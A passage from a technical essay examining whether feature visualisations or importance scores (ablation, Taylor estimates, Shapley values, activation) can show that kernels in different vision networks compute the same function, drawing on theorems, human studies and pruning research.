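where *u* and *v* are units and ∼ means that they behave the same on the relevant images. A method can therefore be unreliable in this sense and still be right about most of the units in a trained network.

### What the theorems cover

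The theorems assume more information than a real visualisation provides. For a function *f* whose inputs and responses all lie between 0 and 1, the observer gets the exact best and worst inputs and the response to each:

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max})$$

A decoder *D* is any rule for guessing the whole function from these four items. One decoder needs no skill. It guesses the value halfway between the lowest and the highest response for every input, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every function *f* in a given class, the class contains a function *f*′ with Φ(*f*′) = Φ(*f*) and

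$$\big\|f'-D(\Phi(f'))\big\|_\infty\ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest error over all inputs. The theorem holds for functions in general, for neural networks, and for networks that minimise the average error on some set of data. It also holds for the narrower classes of piecewise affine functions, which consist of flat or sloping pieces without curves, and monotonic functions, which never change direction.

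The proof uses pairs of functions like these, which have a single pixel as input:

$$f_1(x)=\text{ReLU}(2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-2x)$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and their maximum of 1 at *x* = 1. The first stays at 0 until the pixel is mid-grey and then rises, while the second rises at once and reaches 1 at mid-grey. At *x* = 0.5 their responses are 0 and 1, so any single guess at the response there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Other inputs tie for the minimum or maximum because each function has a flat stretch, but a very slight slope would break the ties and hardly change the gap. These are ordinary counterexamples, since each function needs only one ReLU.

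Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, which is to tell whether the response to a new image lies closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let *M* be the midpoint between the two, and let **1** stand for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For any *f* that is not constant, the class again contains an *f*′ with the same extremes and

$$\big\|\mathbf 1[f'>M]-\mathbf 1[D(\Phi(f'))>M]\big\|_\infty\ \ge\ 1$$

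The decoder gives the wrong answer for at least one input. The table shows what the extremes guarantee for each class of functions.

| What the observer knows about the function | Exact response? | Response within a chosen error? | Closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network that minimises average error | No | No | No |
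| Its slope never exceeds a known limit *L* | No | No | Only for small *L* |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Convex functions do slightly better than the table suggests, since the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter. An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant. With one input it is a straight line, which two points determine, but with two inputs two points are not enough, as *f* and *g* show. Geirhos and colleagues therefore overstate a little what can be recovered. Their proof for two inputs treats an affine function with its minimum at (0, 0) as fully recoverable, but *f* and *g* both have their minimum there.

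The row for affine functions depends on how the search limits the image. The pixels of *f* and *g* cannot go above 1, so both searches end in the same corner. If the search fixes the image's length instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best input is (0.95, 0.32) for *f* and (0.32, 0.95) for *g*, so the pictures differ. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on the image could have this effect. This makes it possible to distinguish first-layer kernels by their pictures, but one can plot those kernels directly. A different limit on the image does not help in general for deeper units, which have ReLUs between them and the pixels.

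### Whether networks process pictures like photographs

Researchers can build networks in which the pictures of units are misleading, while the networks' behaviour on photographs stays almost the same. Geirhos and colleagues devised a sanity check for ordinary networks, which have not been tampered with in this way. If the picture of a "cat" unit shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do as it passes through the network.

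They tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, because everyone knows what those units are supposed to detect. For ten random classes they made ten pictures each, using the method of Olah and colleagues, and fed them back into the network. At every layer they computed the rank correlation between the activity for a picture and the activity for photographs of the same class. They put the results on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. (They had to sample the comparisons, since a full set would have taken about 1,800 years to compute.)

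The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the network processed a picture of a class and photographs of that class about as differently as it processed photographs from different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

A reviewer suggested that the pictures might fail simply because they look unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which, NINCO, contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same class from these collections far more similarly than it processed the pictures and the ImageNet photographs, so an ordinary change of image source doesn't explain the result.

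The check covers only the output units of one network, with one visualisation method. The result may not fully apply to hidden kernels, because their pictures pass through fewer layers and nobody knows in advance what they should show. But the check does show that an input can produce a very high response in a unit by activating the network differently from how photographs do. Two kernels with the same picture may therefore respond alike to inputs of that kind and still respond differently to photographs.

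### What people can predict from pictures

The theorems allow any decoder, but in practice the decoder is a person. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can use images to predict what activates a unit of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

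Ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. With a single reference image, which is how publications often present a unit, accuracy fell to about 65% for a synthetic picture and 73% for a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially clear gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen units.

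One argument for synthetic pictures is that they separate causes from coincidences, which photographs often cannot do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a square, once where this reduced the response most and once where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which version activated the unit more. Fifty people took part online in each condition.

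| Experiment | Task | No reference images | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | Choose between two photographs | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | Choose between two photographs | – | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), 50 people per condition | Choose between two covered versions | 60% | about 67% | 66–67% |

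Synthetic pictures raised accuracy by about seven points compared with no pictures, and photographs raised it by about as much. Always choosing the version in which the main object was still visible would have given 63% accuracy. The results count against the claim that synthetic pictures isolate causes particularly well, although the squares had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered.

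*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people covering 767 units. For every network, photographs helped more than synthetic pictures, and people scored about 80% with them. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two photographs to choose between came from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range.

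Even these scores are somewhat too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the most strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could often rule out the wrong photograph by its resemblance to the least activating images. This effect varies between networks, so it can also distort comparisons. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher than the transformer (83% against 80%), but the transformer's score was further above its baseline.

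The task has a more basic limitation for comparing kernels, because people can score equally well on two quite different units using the same picture. Someone who sees the picture of *f*, two white pixels, will correctly choose (1, 1) over (0, 0) every time, and will do just as well on *g*. High accuracy shows only that a picture helps people recognise what excites a unit most.

### The range of images that excite a unit

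An example from the brain shows how much one picture can omit. Simple cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain angle and width at a certain position. Complex cells respond to the same stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall, a property known as phase invariance. Suppose that a simple cell's response to stripes shifted by an angle θ is ReLU(cos θ), and that an imperfect complex cell's response is 0.9 + 0.1 cos θ:

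| Shift of the stripes | Simple cell | Complex cell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter of a cycle | 0 | 0.9 |
| Half a cycle | 0 | 0.8 |
| Three quarters of a cycle | 0 | 0.9 |

Both cells respond most strongly to the same stripes, so activation maximisation gives the same picture for both. Cadena, Weis and colleagues made this argument in 2018 in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. Repeating the search from several random images does not solve the problem. When they tried this on a model of a complex cell, four of six searches ended at the same best image.

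Their own method searches for a batch of images *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ at once:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \sum_i f(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i \log P(x_i)+\lambda\,\min_{i\ne j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term rewards a strong response, the second rewards images that look natural according to a model *P* of photographs, and the third rewards a large distance between the two most similar images in the batch. The average distance would not work as well because, for the complex cell, it is largest when half the images show one position of the stripes and half show the opposite one, with none in between. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average response above 90% of the maximum.

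In one layer of VGG-19, this made the two most similar images at least twice as different from each other as plain searches did, and up to a hundred times as different for some units. Images for units with random weights could vary far less, so training must have produced most of the variation. Some units were texture detectors, which responded to a pattern such as a dark grid wherever its lines fell. Others were shape detectors, which responded to a form such as a circle only in one place, but despite changes in its colour and size.

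To measure phase invariance, Cadena and colleagues optimised a larger image so that every crop from it would excite the unit as much as possible. This works for texture detectors but not for shape detectors. They applied the same tests to ResNet-50, in layers whose units respond to regions of similar size, and found far fewer phase-invariant units than in VGG-19. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and classify it about equally well.

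Cadena and colleagues compared whole layers and did not pair units with the same picture across the two networks, but their result gives reason to doubt that such units compute the same function. A unit whose picture shows stripes is more likely to ignore their position if it comes from VGG-19 than if it comes from ResNet-50. The method used to make a picture can also hide this difference. Many researchers maximise a unit's response over all positions at once, which favours repeating textures. One VGG-19 unit responded to a circular form with rays in a particular corner, but its picture made this way looked like a field of slanted edges.

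### Units that respond to unrelated things

A single picture does even worse when a unit responds to several unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 unit for cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Suppose that three networks each contain one of these units:

| Unit | Response to cats | Response to cars | Response to birds | Picture shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | a cat |
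| B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | a cat |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | a car |

Comparing pictures would match A with B, although A's function is much closer to C's. The method can therefore match kernels with different functions and miss kernels with similar ones, and a small change in the strength of one response is enough to cause either error.

Borowski and colleagues noticed that the units their participants found hardest often had very varied reference images. Colin and colleagues report that in a later, automated version of these tests, most of the differences between networks came from a minority of very uninterpretable units, linked to superposition. Comparing single pictures will work less well for networks with more polysemantic units.

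Where a kernel responds in a photograph can be just as misleading. In *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*, Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021) found two kernels in VGG-16 with almost the same activation map for one photograph. To see what each kernel responded to, they changed the photograph so that its activation map stayed the same while the other kernels in its layer responded as little as possible. The two images contained different colours. Each kernel's colour stayed the same when they repeated the procedure with other photographs and with an artificial image containing nearly every colour. Three older methods, including the deconvnet, had produced fairly similar images for the two kernels.

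This is one pair from a single network, and a method that silences the other kernels in a layer tends to bring out differences. But it shows why one photograph cannot establish a match: two kernels can respond to the same region for different reasons, such as its colour, texture or shape. Measuring the correlation over thousands of photographs makes a false match much less likely, because the two colours will not always occur together.

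### How often the worst case occurs

The theorems prove that two kernels with the same picture can compute different functions, but they do not show how often this happens in trained kernels. Geirhos and colleagues note that training could easily produce the simple functions in their counterexamples, but they acknowledge that they cannot say whether it does. Finding out would require knowing which functions training tends to produce from realistic images, which is a large unsolved problem.

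The largest error over all inputs is also a strict standard, because a decoder fails it by being wrong about a single grid of pixels, even one no camera would record. For most purposes it would be enough if two kernels with the same picture responded similarly to nearly all photographs, and the theorems do not rule that out.

The human experiments suggest that trained units are less misleading than they could be. Nothing in the mathematics requires the photographs that excite a unit most to resemble its synthetic picture, yet people used such pictures to choose the right photograph 72% to 82% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues reply that an observer who is right about one function would be wrong about another with the same extremes, and cannot tell which of the two they are looking at. That is true if every function is possible. But if training produced misleading units as often as helpful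 ones, people's average score would be close to 50%. The experiments give weaker support for the middle of a unit's range, where people were less accurate and where *f* and *g* differ.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that simpler functions should be easier to understand from pictures. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of a search that started from a photograph. Units whose gradient turned less tended to have higher scores in the human experiments (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score). How far the whole path strayed from a straight line was unrelated to the scores. Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

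A direct test would take many pairs of kernels with nearly identical pictures, one from each of two networks, and measure how closely their responses to ordinary photographs agree. Neither Geirhos and colleagues nor Cadena and colleagues ran such a test. Until someone does, it is reasonable to treat a shared picture as some evidence of a shared function, but hard to say how strong that evidence is.

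### Replies from those who use pictures

Those who rely on feature visualisation never claimed that pictures were sufficient. In a 2017 passage that Geirhos and colleagues quote, Olah and colleagues wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." They recommend combining it with other methods.

The easiest addition is the photographs that excite the unit most. They pass the sanity check automatically because they are photographs. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, however, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures together did no better than those who saw only one kind. The photographs also still show only what produces the unit's strongest responses. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes studies that judge a description of a unit only by the inputs that excite it most, and instead measures the correlation between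 the description and the unit's responses over all inputs. Using all inputs would also help when comparing two kernels.

Showing several diverse pictures deals more directly with invariance and with polysemantic units. Cadena and colleagues' method would separate the simple cell from the complex one, and with enough images it should separate unit A from unit B. However, if the threshold is 90% of the maximum response, a second preference that reaches only 85% may not appear. Two researchers could also choose different pictures for the same unit, one by strength of response and the other by eye. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes pictures for a model that predicts brain activity, not for a kernel, but it shows how the two criteria could differ. For a brain region that responds to faces, every search produced something like a face, and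 the picture with the strongest response was not clearly the most recognisable.

Another possible answer is to make better pictures. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people did the occlusion task using pictures made for VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and they did better with pictures from MACO than with those from Olah and colleagues' method. *VITAL* (2025) makes pictures whose statistics are closer to those of real images, and 58 people found them easier to understand than pictures from older methods. These improvements help people read the pictures, but the logical problem remains, because a clearer view of the peak gives no information about the rest of the function.

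Synthetic tests, such as the tuning curves for curve detectors, do give such information, because they include images that excite a unit only weakly. With the same method, two images would be enough to tell *f* from *g*. But to reply this way is to accept that a picture cannot show what a kernel computes, since the tests measure the function directly and the picture only helps in choosing which tests to run. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using pictures to explore a network and other methods to confirm what one finds.

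The most interesting newer response comes from Zhou and colleagues, with their distribution of images that excite a unit. They criticise the use of top photographs too, because a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the examples and make a feature seem to mean something else. In principle, their distribution *q* escapes the argument from peaks altogether, because anyone who knew both *q* and the distribution *p* of natural images could work back to the response *s*:

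$$s(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)}+\text{constant}$$

In the earlier example with three images and β = 3, the share of image B rose from 0.09 to 0.27, a factor of 3, and that of image C rose from 0.01 to 0.60, a factor of 60. C's growth factor was therefore 20 times B's. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and dividing it by β gives the difference between their responses, which is 1. Two units with the same distribution at the same β must respond identically to all natural images, apart from a constant.

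In practice, people see only samples from the distribution. Zhou and colleagues' raters saw four pictures per feature, which cannot show how much more probable every other image has become, and the sampling is only approximate. With many more samples, one could estimate how the two units' responses compare over a range of images, but running both networks on the same photographs would measure this directly and with far less work.

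## Whether equal importance picks out corresponding kernels

If we can't tell from pictures whether two kernels compute the same function, importance might help narrow the search. One could rank the kernels in each network by importance, then pair those with the same rank. This would work if every function that a task requires had its own fixed importance.

Most importance scores come from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller and faster by deleting unnecessary kernels. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) explain why scores are necessary in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional feature maps, so there are 2⁴²²⁴ possible sets to keep, which is too many to try. Researchers instead score each feature map individually and delete those with the lowest scores.

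### Five ways to score a unit

The cheapest score is the size of the weights. Molchanov and colleagues average the squared weights of a kernel. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, add up the absolute values, which gives the L1 norm:

$$\text{norm}=\sum_j |w_j|$$

The reasoning is that a kernel with small weights has little influence on what follows. A second score is the mean activation, the unit's average response *z* over all *M* positions in the feature map and over many photographs:

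$$\text{activation}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m z_m$$

Ablation measures influence directly. The program sets the unit's response to zero and records how much the loss *C* changes, where the loss is the error that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{ablation}=C(z=0)-C(z)$$

Many researchers use the drop in accuracy instead. Molchanov and colleagues distinguish this signed score from its absolute value. If deleting one unit raises the loss by 0.02 and deleting another lowers it by 0.02, the two have the same absolute score, although the first helps the network and the second harms it.

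Ablation needs a separate test of the network for every unit. Molchanov and colleagues' Taylor estimate is much cheaper because it uses gradients that training computes anyway:

$$\text{Taylor}=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{\partial C}{\partial z_m}\,z_m\right|$$

The gradient gives the change in the loss per unit change in the response, for small changes. Multiplying it by the response extrapolates to removing the response. For example, let the loss be (*z* − 3)² and let *z* be 2. The loss is 1, and setting *z* to zero would raise it to 9, so the actual change is 8. The gradient at *z* = 2 is −2 and the change in *z* is −2, so the estimate is 4. The estimate is too low by 4 because it leaves out the curvature of the loss.

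In a well-trained network the gradients nearly cancel out over the training set. Molchanov and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of the product of gradient and response for each photograph before averaging. If the product is 3 for one photograph and −3 for another, the plain average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 3.

The fifth score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, treat the units of a layer as the players and the network's accuracy as the winnings. Imagine removing all the units and putting them back one by one in random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy when it returns:

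$$\varphi_i=\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|K|}}\Big(\nu(K\cup\{i\})-\nu(K)\Big)$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* units, and ν(*K*) is the accuracy with only the units in *K*. Ablation is the special case that measures a unit's contribution only when that unit is the last to return. The channels in a 64-channel layer can return in about 10⁸⁹ orders, so for real networks researchers estimate the value from a sample of orders.

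### How far the scores agree

Adamczewski and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a layer of three units:

| Units kept | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 65% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

From these accuracies one can work out three scores for each unit, in percentage points:

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
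|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when added to an empty layer | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Loss when removed from the full layer (ablation) | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 25 | 30 |

(Adamczewski and colleagues give 30.3 for unit 3, but the three values have to add up to the 80 points between 10% and 90%.)

The first two rows rank the units in opposite orders. Unit 1 is the most useful on its own, but removing it while the others are present does the least damage. Units 1 and 2 have equal Shapley values, but unit 2's ablation score is twice unit 1's. Ablation scores also aren't additive. Removing unit 1 alone lowers performance by 5 points and removing unit 2 alone lowers it by 10, but removing both lowers it by 45, more than removing any other pair.

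Real networks show more agreement than this. Within one network, ablation scores hardly depend on which photographs are used. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports a correlation of 95.67% between scores computed on the training set and on the test set. Molchanov and colleagues also tried scores that needed less computation than ablation. Among these, the Taylor estimate ranked units most like ablation did, and it gave better pruned networks than weight norm or mean activation.

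Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, compared Shapley values with their own method, importance switches, which multiplies each unit's response by an adjustable share. The shares in a layer add up to 1, and only the shares are trained while the weights stay fixed. Units with large shares after training count as important. They applied both methods to small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and listed the top five units of each layer. The last column gives the overlap expected by chance.

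| Layer | Training images | Units in the layer | Units in both top fives | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | MNIST | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| First convolutional | FashionMNIST | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second convolutional | MNIST | 20 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Second convolutional | FashionMNIST | 20 | 2 | 1.25 |

Adamczewski and Park call the similarity striking, but in the first layer it is not, because two lists of five chosen at random from ten units would usually overlap a good deal. The second layer on MNIST is better evidence, as is a fully connected layer of 25 units, where the two top fives were identical. Both methods seem to pick up something real about which units matter, but in some convolutional layers at most half the units in one method's top five are also in the other's.

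"Equally important" therefore has no definite meaning until one chooses a measure of importance, and two kernels that score the same on one measure may score very differently on another. This problem arises even within one network, and comparing kernels between networks adds others.

### Scores that change when the function doesn't

Rescaling a channel leaves a network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights compensate, because for any positive number *c*

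$$\text{ReLU}\big(c\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)=c\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$$

Take the light-to-dark detector from the first section, with no bias and an outgoing weight of 2, applied to the row 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. Now multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1, −1 | 10, −10 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the next layer at the step | 2 | 2 |
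| L1 norm | 2 | 20 |
| Average squared weight | 1 | 100 |
| Mean activation over the row | 0.14 | 1.43 |
| Share of positions with a response | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |

The norm and the mean activation rise tenfold, and the average squared weight a hundredfold, although the network's behaviour has not changed. The other scores stay the same. Ablation and the Shapley value do not change because removing the unit has the same effect in both versions. Nor does the Taylor estimate, because a response ten times as large is multiplied by a gradient a tenth as large.

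Molchanov and colleagues divide each importance score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. This makes scores comparable across layers, but it can't correct for differences in scale between units in the same layer.

Training rarely produces such an extreme case because it usually includes weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. The squared weights add up to 6 for the original unit and just over 200 for the rescaled one. The sum is smallest, at 5.66, when the original incoming weights are multiplied by about 1.19. Weight decay therefore pushes each unit towards a particular scale, which may explain why weight norms are useful for pruning at all. But that scale depends on the outgoing weights as well as the kernel, so two networks that contain the same detector and use it differently would tend to end up with different norms for it.

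### Two copies of one detector

The measures that rescaling does not change have a different weakness, because they depend on which other units a network contains. Suppose two networks are each 80% accurate with at least one curve detector and 70% accurate with none. Network A has one curve detector, so removing it lowers accuracy by 10 points. Network B has two identical curve detectors, so removing only one does not change accuracy.

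For the Shapley value, imagine the two copies returning to the layer in random order. Whichever comes first gains 10 points and the second gains 0, so each averages 5. Now let network B also contain a fur detector whose absence always costs 5 points, and a dead unit that never responds:

| Unit | Ablation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detector in A | 10 | 10 |
| Each curve detector in B | 0 | 5 |
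| Fur detector in B | 5 | 5 |
| Dead unit in B | 0 | 0 |

The curve detector in A and the two in B compute the same function, but neither ablation nor Shapley value gives B's detectors the same score as A's. Ablation scores each of them the same as B's dead unit, and Shapley value scores each the same as the fur detector. In a network with *n* copies of the curve detector, each copy has a Shapley value of 10/*n* and, for any *n* above 1, an ablation score of 0. Only removing all the copies together shows that the network depends on curves as much as A does.

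The example assumes that the network still gives the right answer when the signal for curves is weaker than usual. When Theiss and colleagues split a unit in two, removing one copy changed the output. Accuracy may not reflect such a change because it measures only whether the answer is right.

Real networks have near-copies more often than exact ones. The four units for green objects that Li and colleagues found in one network, and the three in another, are likely examples, and a unit from the group of four is probably not exactly as important as one from the group of three. Redundancy of some kind is common. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, pruning by Taylor scores cut the classifier ResNet-101 from 44.7 million to 31.2 million weights and raised its error only from 22.63% to 22.65%. Many units in such a network must have importance close to zero. They are equally important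 only in the sense that the network can do without them, which gives no reason to expect any two of them to have the same function.

### Equal losses in different classes

Even when a unit has no copies, a single importance score doesn't show what the unit was important for. Zhou, Sun and colleagues showed how much this matters by ablating single units of AlexNet and ResNet-18, which they had trained on ImageNet and on the 365 scene classes of Places.

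One unit in the fifth layer of the Places version of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the three convolutional layers plotted for this network, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, but for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

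When every class has the same number of test photographs, the overall loss in accuracy is the average of the losses in each class. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 36.5 points on bedrooms and has no effect on other classes therefore has an overall score of 0.1, and so does a unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 36.5 points only on waterfalls. These two units would rank equally by overall accuracy.

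Measuring importance by overall accuracy instead of accuracy on the worst-affected class can even reverse a ranking of units. Removing units that responded selectively to one class tended to cause smaller overall losses but larger losses in the worst-affected class. Of the attributes Zhou, Sun and colleagues examined, only the L1 norm was associated with larger losses on both measures.

Training methods also change how importance is distributed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained another version of AlexNet with dropout in its fifth layer, randomly switching off half of the channels at each step. Every unit in that layer mattered much less to the class most harmed by its removal, while units in the fourth layer mattered more. This network was 2% less accurate. Batch normalisation, which standardises the responses during training, had a similar but weaker effect without lowering accuracy much.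 Such changes may preserve a unit's rank within its layer but not its score, so equal scores in networks trained by different methods are not comparable.

Comparing units by their full lists of class losses looks far more promising than comparing them by their average loss. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places from five seeds and tested whether a unit's responses predict which class it matters to most. They fitted a simple classifier to the fifth-layer units of three of the networks and tested it on units of the other two. The classifier used how well each unit's responses lined up with 1,198 visual concepts, such as objects and textures, and correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38.67% of units. Two other descriptions of the units worked about as well. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the link between a unit's responses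 and the class it matters to most carries over to new seeds. The classifier was still wrong for most units, and the experiment did not pair units across networks.

### The most active kernels in four networks

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether units of equal rank have the same function. In the supplement to their comparison of four networks, Net1 to Net4, they sorted each layer's units by mean activation over ImageNet's validation photographs and looked at which units ranked highest.

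The sorted values were much the same in all four networks. In each layer, most units had fairly similar averages, and a few had averages ten to a hundred times the lowest. The networks differed most in their highest values. In the second layer, the highest average ranged from 49 to about 120, even though all four networks had trained with the same weight decay.

But the units in the same places on these lists were often different:

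| | Net1 | Net2 | Net3 | Net4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain black or light blue among the most active first-layer kernels | The top two | Not in the top eight | Not in the top eight | – |
| Most active edge detector in the first layer | Horizontal | Vertical | Vertical | Horizontal |
| Average of the second-layer unit for horizontal lines | 121.8 | 27.2 | Not in the top eight | 26.9 |

Pairing by rank would match a detector of plain colour in Net1 with something else in Net2, and a horizontal edge detector with a vertical one. It would also miss units that are similar. Net2 and Net4 had units like the second-layer unit for horizontal lines, but with less than a quarter of its activity. Li and colleagues had expected whatever in the photographs made black and blue dominate one network to do the same in the others, and were surprised by the inconsistency.

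The most active first-layer kernels were alike in responding to coarse patterns, while the least active ones responded to fine detail. Li and colleagues attribute this to the photographs, in which gradual changes in brightness carry more energy than rapid ones. A coarse kernel therefore responds strongly whether or not the network makes much use of it. In the second layer, the least active units seemed to detect rare and specific things. Such a unit can have a very low average activation because what it detects seldom appears, and still be essential when it does.

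The test is seriously limited because activity is only one proxy for importance, and a poor one, since it depends on how common a pattern is and on the scale of the unit. A difference in scale might even explain the horizontal-line units, if Net1's version has larger incoming weights and smaller outgoing ones. Li and colleagues also judged by eye which units were similar, and at the bottom of the lists the averages were so close that the exact order means little. They concluded that units that detect similar patterns mostly have similar activation statistics, with some differences. The evidence is enough to rule out pairing kernels by their rank in activity, but it can't show that the four networks depended on different features, because nobody removed any units to test this.

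### Importance and recurrence in 162 models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, though not of kernels. Their 162 vision models included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, and the rest had other or mixed designs. Each model processed 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They compared which photographs each model represents as similar, rather than comparing single neurons, because neurons have no fixed correspondence across models.

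For each pair of photographs *i* and *j*, they computed a similarity from the activity *z* in the model's second-to-last layer. They then approximated the whole table of similarities with 50 dimensions that can't be negative:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{50}W_{ik}W_{jk},\qquad W_{ik}\ge 0$$

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the difference in activity between two photographs grows, and *W*ᵢₖ is the strength of dimension *k* in photograph *i*. If dimension *k* is strong in all photographs of dogs and zero elsewhere, it makes those photographs similar to one another and has no effect on other pairs.

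The universality of a dimension measures how well it recurs in the other models. For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one and computed the squared cosine similarity of each matched pair:

$$\text{universality}(m,k)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\ne m}\cos^2\big(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

Here *w* is the list of a dimension's strengths over all the photographs, π(*k*) is the partner of dimension *k* in model *m*′, and *M* is the number of models. They corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. Because the score is an average, a dimension that matches well in half the models can get the same score as one that matches moderately in all of them.

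The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model gives slightly different dimensions each time, and these agreed with a median score of 0.84. Even the most universal dimensions therefore recur only imperfectly across models. About 80% of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and one in the bottom quarter.

Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs in which a given dimension was strongest. People found no shared theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by kind of object, such as animals or food. Across all dimensions, universality correlated at 0.63 with how much of a dimension's variation lay between object categories rather than within them.

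Mahner and colleagues measured a dimension's importance by how much the explained variation of the similarity table dropped when they removed it. Importance had almost no correlation with universality (0.01 over all dimensions, with a median of 0.08 within single models). Dimensions found in hardly any other model contributed about as much to a model's similarities as dimensions that recur widely.

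This undermines an assumption behind pairing by rank. The method works only if an important component of one network has a counterpart in another, and here importance barely predicted whether it did. A dimension accounts for much of the table if it is strong in many photographs, whether or not any other model has it.

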